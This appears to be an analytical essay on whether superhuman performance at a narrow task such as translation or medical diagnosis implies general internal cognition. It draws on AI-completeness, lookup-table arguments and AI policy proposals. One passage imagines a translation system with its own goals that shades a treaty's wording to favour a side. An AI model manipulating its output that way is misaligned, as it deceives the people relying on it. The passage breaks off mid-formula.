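# Whether superhuman performance on a narrow task requires general internal cognition

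## What is the claim, and what would count as general cognition?

An AI system can have a single job and still need to know a great deal to do it well. A translation service, for example, only takes text in one language and returns text in another. It has a narrow interface, meaning a restricted form of input and output. To translate better than any human translator, it might need only a very fine grasp of words and grammar, or it might need to understand most of what people write about.

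Human translators constantly need knowledge of things other than language. If an English novel mentions "her uncle", a translator working into Hindi has to find out which side of the family he is on, perhaps from a remark two hundred pages earlier, because Hindi has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother. If a word in a mathematical proof is ambiguous, a translator who cannot follow the proof has to guess its meaning. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) writes that fully general, human-quality translation would require knowledge of subjects including human motivations, cultural references and sports, and that deep knowledge of chemistry or geophysics could improve it further.

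### How developers build such systems

Almost all important AI systems today are neural networks, mathematical structures with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Developers choose a score that measures how well the network performs, then adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the score, rather than writing rules for the task. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a physicist's essay on AI policy, gives image recognition as an example. The network outputs a probability for each possible label, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the right one. The training procedure shifts the weights so that the right label gets a higher probability next time, and repeats this a huge number of times. Because the score depends only on the output, training produces whatever internal processing happens to raise the score, and nobody chooses what the individual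 weights will represent.

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, using a large share of everything people have written. They then train it further on human feedback. These models are general-purpose, meaning they can be used for many tasks, whereas a specialised model serves one task or domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes newer "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power on intermediate steps before a final answer, with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. A translation service built on such a model could produce pages of working that the customer never sees in order to translate one sentence.

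Drexler's report proposes a picture of advanced AI as a collection of services, of which translation is a typical example. A service is an AI system that performs a defined task on request and returns a result. In this picture, developers automate one task after another, including the tasks that make up AI research, until some services develop new services. Together, the services could then do anything people want done, at a level above human ability, although none of them is an all-purpose agent pursuing its own aims. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, an account of the report for lay readers, imagines a future Google Translate that translates between hundreds of languages and easily handles multilingual puns, but writes that "it would just be a translation app".

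### The inference and the objection to it

One might then infer that a system with a narrow function also has narrow cognition. Alexander comes close to this claim in remarking that nobody could ask a superhuman campaign-running service to design a rocket, just as nobody could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. Aguirre offers a broader version, holding that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably devise a way to score performance and train a narrow system to do the task better than a person could.

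The objection runs as follows, with translation as the case:

1. The inputs can concern anything. People write about tax law, heart surgery, cricket and their mothers, and any of it may need translating.
2. To be more accurate than the best human translators, the service has to get the rare, hard inputs right as well as the common, easy ones.
3. Getting the hard inputs right takes broad knowledge, and reasoning that works on problems unlike those in the training data.
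4. So a service that translates better than the best humans has general cognition inside it, however narrow its interface.

The argument does not rule out narrow superhuman systems for tasks whose inputs all fall within one small domain. In chess, for example, every input is a chess position, and knowledge of chemistry does not help evaluate it. Translation can involve any subject, but that alone does not show that it requires general cognition. Someone could accept the first two premises and still reject the third, arguing that a large enough bag of heuristics (many separate rules of thumb, each right for some inputs, with no single procedure behind them) might also cover the hard cases.

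Language models are the best evidence that the original inference is not valid as it stands. Their training task, predicting the next word, is simple to state. Aguirre notes that some people call them narrow AI for this reason, but rejects the label as misleading, because predicting text well requires so many different abilities that training for it produces a surprisingly general system. This is in tension with Aguirre's own claim about well-defined tasks, because next-word prediction is well defined and has a clear score, yet it produced a general system. Its inputs, like those of translation but unlike those of chess, can be about anything.

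Alexander raises a related difficulty. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from. People who face them fall back on common sense, which they presumably have because they understand thousands of domains, "from gardening to ballistics". On Alexander's reading, Drexler grants that services for such tasks may need a relatively complete model of the world and the ability to reason across domains, and denies only that they need to be agents. So CAIS does not rely on inferring narrow cognition from narrow function, and readers who draw that inference from the translation example are adding it themselves.

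### Three meanings of "general"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "general", which can refer to breadth of knowledge, to reasoning that transfers to new problems, or to goals that reach beyond the task. A system can have some of these without the others. A search engine's index covers nearly every subject but does no reasoning. A theorem prover can reason from axioms that nobody has tried before, with no information about everyday subjects. Human translators have all three. Their goals beyond the task include earning the fee, and a translator might also shade the wording of a treaty to help the side they favour. A translation system with such goals would choose its words partly for their later effects.

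The inference from narrow function to narrow cognition concerns breadth and transfer, so general cognition here means a broad world model together with reasoning that also works on problems outside the task. A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which a system can use for prediction. It may cover many domains or only one, as a chess program's does. General cognition requires both breadth and transfer. An enormous phrase book could cover every subject, but it would fail on any sentence it didn't contain. A system whose reasoning transferred to new problems but whose world model was narrow would not understand the family tree or the cricket match.

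"Outside the task" refers to what the machinery could do, even though this may never be visible through the interface. If the translation service is given a physics exam in French, it returns the exam in English with the questions unanswered. It counts as having general cognition if the same weights would provide most of what is needed to answer those questions once an engineer replaced the translation interface. Breadth and transfer both come in degrees, so reasonable people will disagree about some systems.

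Aguirre uses slightly different categories: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Generality here covers both breadth and transfer, while goals beyond the task fit most closely under autonomy. Aguirre thinks the danger comes mostly from combining all three, but warns that pushing hard on any one tends to raise the others, and that people might easily make a very general and capable system autonomous. Drexler is more confident that broad knowledge can serve a bounded task safely. They disagree about goals and control, and someone could hold either view and still believe that a superhuman translator needs general cognition.

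### Superhuman on average and superhuman on every input

A system is superhuman, in the ordinary sense, if it is more accurate than the best human experts on a stated measure and set of inputs. This accuracy is nearly always an average, so it depends on the task distribution, which is the range of inputs the system meets and how often it meets each. A much stronger claim is that the system does at least as well as the best human on every input. The objection's second premise is true by definition if "superhuman" has this stronger meaning, but may be false if it means "superhuman on average".

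A machine can translate more accurately than the best humans overall and still fail at most of the sentences that require real understanding. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one sentence in a hundred is hard in this way. The best human translators get 97% of the ordinary sentences right and 60% of the hard ones, or 96.6% overall. A machine that gets 99% of the ordinary sentences right but only 10% of the hard ones scores 98.1% overall.

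More generally, let h be the share of hard inputs. The machine wins on average whenever

(1 − h) × (its lead on ordinary inputs) > h × (its deficit on hard inputs).

If one sentence in a hundred is hard and human translators get 60% of those right, a machine that failed every hard sentence could still beat them overall by being a little over 0.6 percentage points more accurate on the ordinary ones. But if the translators already got 99.8% of ordinary sentences right, the machine could gain at most 0.2 points there, and it would have to get more than about 40% of the hard sentences right to win. The pressure towards general cognition is therefore stronger the closer humans already are to perfect on routine work.

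The distribution of inputs can also change. An opponent who wants the system to fail will send it only hard inputs, so h will be close to 1 and the lead on routine work will hardly matter. A heavy penalty for errors has a similar effect. Aguirre's example is driving, a nominally narrow task that fairly small AI systems perform with fair reliability. But Aguirre concedes that the reliability such a safety-critical task demands takes extensive knowledge and understanding of the real world.

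### What hangs on the answer

Several proposals for AI policy would permit superhuman narrow tools while holding back general systems. They need some way of telling which is which.

Aguirre's proposal is the most detailed. Governments would cap the computation behind any AI output, initially at 10^27 arithmetic operations, and would license powerful systems in tiers. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if no one could prove them at fault. A developer could qualify for a "safe harbor" from strict liability by showing, for example, that a system is weak, narrow or passive.

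Aguirre defines "narrow" in two ways that can conflict. In one place, narrow AI is defined by its behaviour, as AI whose scope is about as predictable as that of conventional software. Elsewhere, Aguirre adds that it lacks general intelligence or the ability to transfer what it has learned, which concerns the system's internals. A chess program meets both definitions. If the objection is right, a superhuman translator would meet only the first, because the service only ever translates but the weights behind it could do much else. A court would then grant the translator the safe harbour if it went by behaviour, despite the general cognition inside, and refuse it if it went by internals.

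Aguirre's scheme also caps computation regardless of how narrow a system is, and a translator might claim the scheme's safe harbour as a passive system. Aguirre allows for intermediate designs too, in which developers spend half of a computation budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. But passivity is a property of the whole product. Aguirre observes that developers can turn language models into agents by adding surrounding software, so anyone who obtained the weights inside a passive translator could do the same. The weights' contents would therefore matter to a regulator even if the service itself never misbehaved.

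In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that Microsoft's new superintelligence team similarly aims to build systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and gave medical diagnosis as the main example. Suleyman argued that building a series of domain-specific superintelligences "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges", meaning that it should be easier to make the systems care about people and to keep them under control.

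Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters, each beginning with a short summary of the patient. The diagnostician, human or machine, can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and receives only the information it requests. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached 85.5% accuracy in its most accurate configuration, while practising physicians averaged 20%.

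Its interface is narrow, with those three kinds of action. An off-the-shelf general-purpose language model does the diagnosing, and MAI-DxO instructs it to play a panel of five doctors, including a devil's advocate and one who watches costs. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel, so most of the accuracy was there before Microsoft added anything specific to medicine. The panel helped more by lowering costs. In a cheaper configuration, it matched o3's accuracy at $2,397 a case instead of $7,850. This shows that a "domain specific" product can contain a general model, though it doesn't prove that diagnosis at that level requires one. Any extra safety in such a product has to come from the restrictions around the model.

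The result also compares averages. The system got about one case in seven wrong on a set of unusually hard cases. Suleyman writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but Nori and colleagues report 20% as the mean for generalist physicians, a figure that doesn't show how the best specialists would have done.

Microsoft has since shifted its emphasis towards human control. In June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced a flagship reasoning model alongside specialised ones for images, speech and code. It also promised a health model, developed with the Mayo Clinic, that is meant to surpass general-purpose systems across "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning". It described humanist superintelligence as tools that stay subordinate to human goals, and did not repeat the claim that specific domains make containment easier. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct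 for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's 37-page draft code of conduct, intended to guide model development from 2027, also centres on human control. A company can demand human control of a general system as well as a narrow one, so this later position depends less on distinguishing the two.

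## What does it mean to call a problem AI-complete?

A problem is AI-complete if fully solving it would let people solve every other problem in AI too. AI researchers were using the term for tasks that seem to need general cognition decades before the first large language model. A proof that translation is AI-complete would strongly support the objection's third premise, that the hard inputs require broad knowledge and reasoning that transfers.

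According to *AI-complete* (2009), an online encyclopedia article, Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. In a 1987 doctoral thesis on programs that daydream, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem, and thought that anyone who solved one such problem could solve all the others. By 1991 the term had reached the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond. Its entry, also titled *AI-complete*, describes such a problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence, and which is therefore "just too hard". The two examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. According to the entry, all attempts "so far" had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence these tasks seemed to require,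 though the tasks might look self-contained. The year in brackets after "so far" was 1991 in the early version, 1993 in a later one and 2003 in the current one.

The slang meaning is a guess about difficulty. Montalvo's analogy promises something stronger, because computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete.

### NP-completeness and reductions

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. They call this polynomial time.

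NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. Anyone can check a proposed timetable quickly by going through the pairs of exams that share a student. Finding a timetable that works may be much harder. With 50 exams, there are 3^50 ways to assign the slots, or about 7 × 10^23.

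A reduction is a procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The exam problem reduces to a colouring puzzle in which each dot is an exam, each colour is a time slot, and a line joins two dots if a student takes both exams. The puzzle is to decide whether three colours are enough to give joined dots different colours. Drawing the dots and lines takes little time, so a fast method for the colouring puzzle is also a fast method for the timetable.

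A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that such problems exist, and Richard Karp published a list of 21 the next year. The colouring puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, though nobody knows whether such a method exists.

The analogy with AI is imperfect because, as Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), complexity theorists generally call a problem intractable when it seems at least as hard for humans as for computers. The Jargon File's examples are easier for humans than for computers, since most people see and speak without effort. A formal theory of AI-completeness therefore has to represent human abilities mathematically, and at least three groups have tried to do this.

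### Hardness by agreement

In the 2003 computer security paper *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted tests that people pass and programs fail. Programs were signing up for thousands of free e-mail accounts a minute, and Yahoo! had begun asking new users to read a distorted word. The researchers needed to define a hard AI problem so they could say how secure such a test is.

It defines an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is the set of possible inputs, such as images of distorted words, D is the probability of each input, and f gives the correct answer to each. At least some people must answer more than a share δ of the inputs correctly. A program solves the problem to the standard (δ, τ) if it always finishes within time τ and correctly answers at least a share δ of inputs drawn from D. The problem is hard if no current program does this and "the AI community agrees it is hard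 to find such a solution".

Von Ahn and colleagues rely on agreement because, they argue, nobody can prove that programs are unable to pass a test that people pass. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes. Cryptographers similarly assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. Von Ahn and colleagues also note that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. A problem is "hard" in this sense only as of a certain date, a qualification the Jargon File makes with the words "so far".

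Von Ahn and colleagues use reductions in their CAPTCHA paper, requiring that any program with high success on a test could help solve the AI problem underlying it. But the reduction covers only that problem. A program that beats Yahoo!'s test has shown that it can read distorted words, which is no evidence that it knows anything about chemistry or family relationships. The definition therefore requires hardness but not completeness, and they warned readers not to inspect it "with a philosophical eye".

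### Counting the human's share of the work

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, let a Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer, consult a human. The human serves as an oracle, which in complexity theory means a black box that answers certain questions on request. They describe the work needed to solve a problem as a pair ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H measures the human's work and Φ_M the machine's.

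Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, work through an example from Shahaf and Amir. There are n items to sort into two groups, and each item has a number x. Items with x above some threshold belong in group 1 and the rest in group 0. The machine doesn't know the threshold, but a person can classify any single item correctly. One method is to ask the person about all n items. A better one has three steps:

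1. The machine sorts the items by x, which takes about n log n steps.
2. The person classifies the item in the middle. If it belongs in group 1, so does everything above it; if it belongs in group 0, so does everything below it.
3. The machine repeats the question with the middle of whatever remains unclassified.

Each answer settles half of the remaining items, so the person answers only about log₂ n questions, or about ten for a thousand items. The complexity changes from ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩ to ⟨O(log n), O(n log n)⟩, where O(n) means "grows at most in proportion to n" and the other expressions are read the same way.

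The encyclopedia article lists similar pairs for other problems. Recognising printed text has complexity ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩, so the human does a fixed amount of work however long the text is, and the machine does the rest in polynomial time. The Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, has complexity ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩ for a conversation of n sentences. In effect, the machine passes each sentence to the human. If the human can't remember the conversation, the machine has to resend all of it each time, which raises the machine's work to O(n²).

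These pairs are a sensible measure of how much human help a task still needs, but they are less informative about the kind of help. In the sorting example, the person compares a value with a threshold, while in the Turing test they may draw on everything they know. Both count as calls to the oracle in the model, so it can't distinguish a task that needs a person's general knowledge from one that needs only their eyesight. That distinction is what matters for judging the cognition inside a translator.

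Crouser and colleagues add that real people get tired, make mistakes and sometimes need to ask a clarifying question before they can answer. Shahaf and Amir's framework can model some of these limits, for example with oracles that take time or are right only with a certain probability, but its oracles cannot ask questions.

### The human oracle

*AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) copies NP-completeness most directly. Yampolskiy imagines a "human oracle", a function that uses human minds to turn any string of text or data into another string. One version, HumanBest, can do anything that any human can do, and another, HumanAverage, returns the average human decision. An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve.

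The definition of AI-completeness then follows that of NP-completeness. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem can be converted into it in the same way, whether or not people can solve all of it.

Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test is AI-complete. The test is an AI problem because passing it means performing like a human, which the human oracle does by definition. Every other AI problem can be converted into it because the judge can pose the problem to the machine as a question and expect the human oracle's answer. Yampolskiy then reduces the Turing test to question answering, provided the questions can include earlier parts of the conversation. He reduces question answering to speech understanding by using software to read the questions aloud.

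The argument is short because its definitions already contain most of the conclusion. If a Turing test may include any question a human can answer, then passing every possible Turing test requires answering every such question. The argument also switches between the two oracles. HumanBest can do the work of the best mathematicians, but a machine can pass for human by resembling someone who would admit to having no idea how to prove the theorem, so passing the test guarantees at most the abilities of the person imitated. Using HumanAverage throughout would repair the argument but make its conclusion much weaker.

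### A puzzle hidden in a translation

Yampolskiy lists machine translation as a probable AI-complete problem, alongside foreign policy and dreaming, without proving it. But the paper offers a rule of thumb for finding reductions: check whether any question from a Turing test could be encoded as an instance of the problem, and whether the solution would then give the answer. Chess fails because a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information. Translation accepts any text at all, so the encoding is easy. Consider this passage, for translation into Spanish:

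> Exactly one of Anna, Boris and Carl stole the ring, and exactly one of them is telling the truth. Boris says that Carl stole it. Carl says that he didn't. Anna says that she didn't. The thief apologised the next day.

Spanish has *ladrón* for a male thief and *ladrona* for a female one. Only one person in the puzzle can be telling the truth. If Boris stole the ring, Carl and Anna both are, and if Carl stole it, Boris and Anna both are. If Anna stole it, only Carl is. So the thief is Anna, and the last sentence needs *la ladrona*, which a translator who defaults to the masculine form would get wrong.

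The same trick works for any yes-or-no question:

1. Write out the question in full, for example whether a given list of 50 exams fits into three time slots.
2. Add that if the answer is yes, Anna became the school doctor, and if it is no, Boris did.
3. Add "The new doctor arrived on Monday" and ask for a Spanish translation.
4. Read off the answer: *la doctora* means yes and *el doctor* means no.

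A longer answer needs one sentence for each binary digit. A translator could avoid answering by using a phrase that fits either sex, so the marking scheme must require the gendered noun. Otherwise this is a polynomial-time reduction, since writing the text takes hardly longer than writing the question.

This argument implies that flawless translation is too hard even for people. The exam problem is NP-complete, so flawless translation is at least as hard as everything in NP. The doctor's sex could also depend on whether some computer program ever stops running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for all programs. No machine can therefore translate every such text correctly, and nobody supposes that human translators can. On Yampolskiy's definitions, this makes unrestricted translation AI-hard, and only translation restricted to texts people can get right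 could be AI-complete. Yampolskiy draws the same distinction for programming, which is AI-hard because many programming tasks are beyond people.

Suppose, though, that a machine could correctly translate every text that some human could, including those with hidden puzzles. Anyone could then use it to answer any question people can answer, by putting the question into a story and reading the answer from the nouns in the translation. Because rewording the question this way takes little effort and adds no intelligence of its own, the inference from a narrow task to general problem-solving ability is sound at this level of performance.

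### All inputs and likely inputs

NP-completeness and AI-completeness concern the worst case, in which a method must succeed on every possible input. No translation service has to meet that standard. Published accuracy figures measure average performance over some distribution of tasks, and a method can be almost perfect on average yet still fail on some inputs.

People use translation services for contracts, menus and love letters, and hardly ever for a text whose grammar depends on an exam timetable. Suppose one text in a million contains such a puzzle. A system that fails on all of them loses 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. A test set of 3,000 texts has about a 0.3% chance of containing even one, so the developers would probably never notice the failures.

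Von Ahn and colleagues show that repeating a test can widen any gap between people and programs. For example, a program that passes 10% of the time will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time. But each repetition draws its input from the same distribution D, unless an attacker chooses the inputs. If D almost never produces a hidden puzzle, a modest number of repetitions will almost never produce one either.

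NP-complete problems have the same gap. The general timetabling problem is NP-complete, but software works well enough for many schools because real timetables tend to have structure that makes them easier than the worst cases.

A reduction would tell us about average performance only if it turned ordinary questions into ordinary texts, like those customers send, but the doctor story turns them into bizarre ones. A better argument for general cognition in translators requires finding everyday sentences that take knowledge of the world to translate, as Yehoshua Bar-Hillel tried to do in 1960, and then establishing how common they are, which is an empirical question that no proof of AI-completeness can settle.

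Yampolskiy's formal definition also excludes performance above the human level. His AI problems are by construction those that humans can solve, and the human oracle's output is the standard of correctness, so a translation cannot count as better than any human's. He does describe a "universal intelligence" that outperforms every other agent in all environments, but as a separate region on a diagram. Alex_Altair and Costanza R, in *AI-Complete*, a reference article on an AI alignment forum, likewise observe that researchers tend to frame such problems at the human level, though there may be many problems that AIs can solve and humans cannot. Under Von Ahn and colleagues' definition, f can be right where most people are wrong, because the program that distorts a word starts from the original word. A machine could therefore score above most people without being able to do anything else.

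### Tasks that once carried the label

The 2009 encyclopedia article listed object recognition, a part of computer vision, among the problems that researchers suspected were AI-complete. In 2015, neural networks beat an estimate of human accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. These specialised models, trained on labelled pictures, couldn't read a sentence or plan a journey. Mueller's claim did not hold for this task, because solving it did not enable anyone to solve the rest of AI.

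One can reply that sorting photographs into categories is only part of the vision problem. Stuart Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia of AI, which Yampolskiy quotes, said that general intelligence may be needed to interpret images "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". That condition makes the claim hard to refute, because whenever a specialised system succeeds, its success can be taken as proof that the task was too narrow. As of 2026, general-purpose models trained on both text and images can describe a scene and answer questions about it, which is closer to interpreting images in this broad sense.

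The suspicion that a task requires general ability has held up better for programming. Yampolskiy wrote in 2012 that no program could turn a plain-language description into working software outside strictly restricted domains. General-purpose language models, trained on a huge range of text as well as code, now do this routinely and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Translation is a more mixed case. Specialised networks trained on pairs of translated sentences took over much of machine translation in the late 2010s, but general-purpose language models now also translate, as one ability among many.

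The Turing test is the most awkward case because it is the only task here that has been proved to be AI-complete. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego ran five-minute text conversations in which judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing an assigned persona, as the human more often than they chose the real person. By Yampolskiy's theorem, a machine that passes the test can solve every AI problem. GPT-4.5 plainly couldn't, and the theorem still holds only because five minutes of small talk cover very few of the questions a judge might ask.

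So the label has been a fair guide to which tasks developers would end up giving to general-purpose models, at least for language tasks. But this doesn't show that the tasks required such models. Developers train general-purpose models for many reasons, including the convenience of having one model for hundreds of jobs, and a specialised programming or translation system of the same quality might have been possible even if no one built one.

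## Can performance alone show what is inside a system?

Developers mostly choose general-purpose models for language tasks, but that choice doesn't show that the tasks require them. A more direct approach would be to infer from a system's performance what must be happening inside it. The classic objection is that a machine could perform perfectly by looking up every answer.

### A machine that looks everything up

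Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers with a very large grant who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on Block's Aunt Bertha. A simple machine then uses the list to take a Turing test:

1. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
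2. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth.
3. They carry on like this until the hour is up.

Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, although it only compares strings of letters. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Another example is a man who plays two grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other, and copies each one's moves onto the other board. Both grandmasters would think they were facing a brilliant player.

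In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) replies that nobody needs to write the table by hand. If programmers had a working computer model of a human mind, they could run it in advance on every possible conversation and store the results. The table would then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and McDermott sees no good reason to attribute mental states to the program but not to the table.

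Whoever is right about minds, the table is like the enormous phrase book, with breadth but no reasoning that transfers.

### How big the table would be

A lookup table for translation would need an entry for every text a customer might send. An adult English speaker knows roughly 20,000 words, which can form 20,000^20, or about 10^86, strings of 20 words. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold a million entries.

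Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that about 10^30 of them are grammatical, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 make sense. A large data centre could hold a table of 10^15 sentences and their translations, which would take up 200 petabytes at 200 bytes per pair. To fill the table, each person on Earth would have to translate about 120,000 sentences.

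But a table of single sentences could not reliably choose the right Hindi word for "uncle" when the clue is two hundred pages back. It would need entries for longer passages, and their number grows exponentially with length. Block's figures imply 10^30 passages of two sentences and 10^1500 of a hundred sentences, the same number he gives for an hour's conversation.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and a single imaginary counterexample refutes a definition. He also suggests ways to shrink the table. The conversation could be restricted to Basic English, which has 850 words, but that still allows about 4 × 10^58 strings of 20 words, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Alternatively, the machine could imitate an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things,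 using a smaller table and some tricks for changing the subject. This would not work for a superhuman translator, which can't misread the text or change the subject.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, calculated that a memorising machine could last no more than a few seconds in a Turing test, given the limits on how much information space and time can hold and transmit. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) gives the argument, and Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the figure.

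### Adding without a table

A physically possible system that can't look up all its answers has to work some of them out. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) illustrates this with a person who can't add, sitting in a room with a book. People outside pass in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person uses the book to find the total.

Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number on the sheet gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on until the last leads to the answer. Someone using Book A would not be adding. But the book would need 10^200 entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, as Levesque assumes, which is far more than the usual estimate, each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries.

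Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of the sums of every pair of digits, with instructions for using it. The reader starts with the right-hand column, adds its digits one at a time to a running total, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Levesque argues that anyone who memorised Book B would really be adding, even if they had never heard of addition. With perhaps one more page, the book would work for any amount of numbers, however long.

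Book B contains a table too, so using one doesn't rule out adding. Levesque also imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10^20 entries, about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. A person who used it repeatedly to total the twenty numbers would still be adding, in blocks of ten digits instead of one, but a person who used it once to add two numbers would only be looking up the answer. The important comparison is between the number of possible inputs and the space for storing answers.

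The same comparison works for a neural network with a trillion two-byte weights, which take up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if only 10^15 sentences make sense, that leaves about a sixtieth of a bit for each. A network of this size that translated most of them correctly could not be storing the translations separately, so it would have to use the same machinery for many sentences.

This argument is weaker for common inputs. Levesque considers a partial Book A, with answers to only 10^20 of the possible sheets, and dismisses it because a random sheet would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of being in it. But people often send translation services the same sentences, such as "Where is the station?", so a modest table could cover a useful share of requests.

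The other limitation is that Book B only adds. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no general cognition. A compact system has to compute something, but the computation can be specific to the task. For translation, it might consist of many rules about word order, endings and common phrases, which would take up far less space than a table of sentences.

Levesque thinks conversation in Chinese is even harder to fake than addition, and concludes that anyone who memorised a book that made them fluent would understand Chinese. This step is less secure, because any procedure that always gives the right total more or less counts as adding, but nobody has a comparable account of what counts as understanding a sentence.

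Block anticipated that someone might appeal to size by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He answers that this definition already sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. Similarly, we can learn about what is inside the translator from its accuracy only if we also know facts about its construction, such as how much it can store.

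### Buying skill with data

Someone who plays chess brilliantly probably has good general abilities, because they must have used those abilities to learn the game. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines because developers can produce skill in other ways, by building their own knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it unlimited training data.

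Chollet describes a very simple program that could master any video game. It stores past situations with a good response to each, and in a new situation it uses the response from the most similar stored one. This would work because developers can run the game to generate as many situations as they like. More examples would improve its play without making it better at anything else.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players in a restricted version of the game with 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

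Chollet concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of other tasks. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its initial knowledge and its experience.

This argument works best for tasks like video games, where data is unlimited. In translation, the supply of good human examples is finite, and there are far too many possible texts to cover densely. The stored sentence most similar to "Her uncle paid for the wedding" may be about an uncle on the other side of the family, for whom some languages use a different word. To find the right match, the program would need a measure of similarity that accounted for the family tree, and building that measure would then be most of the difficulty of translation.

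In 2019, Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time could handle only inputs close to their training examples. He proposed ARC, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, to measure stronger kinds of generalisation. The best models now score highly on the original puzzles, so his judgment no longer fits them, and harder versions have followed. By Chollet's standard, though, a high score is weaker evidence of generality if the developers trained the model for puzzles of that type.

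Chollet's definition also suggests a test for the translator. An engineer could replace its interface and train it briefly to answer physics questions. If it learned from a few hundred examples what an untrained network could not learn from a million, most of the physics must already have been in its weights. A regulator using Aguirre's second definition of narrow AI, which concerns a system's internals, could run this test but would need access to the weights.

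### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Performance on many tasks is better evidence of what is inside a system than performance on one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They also show that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices without looking inside the agent.

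People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 to support a similar conclusion. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller must be deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same circumstances. A controller that did the same thing in all circumstances would meet that requirement.

In the new theorem, the environment is a finite set of states, such as the possible positions of a robot and the doors in a building. The agent sees which state it is in and has at least two actions available. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, written P_ss′(a), never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here means an approximation of these probabilities, which are enough to predict the results of any plan.

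A goal is either a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest list.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. Richens and colleagues assume that this rule is deterministic, but not that it is perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less,

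agent's probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability of success possible.

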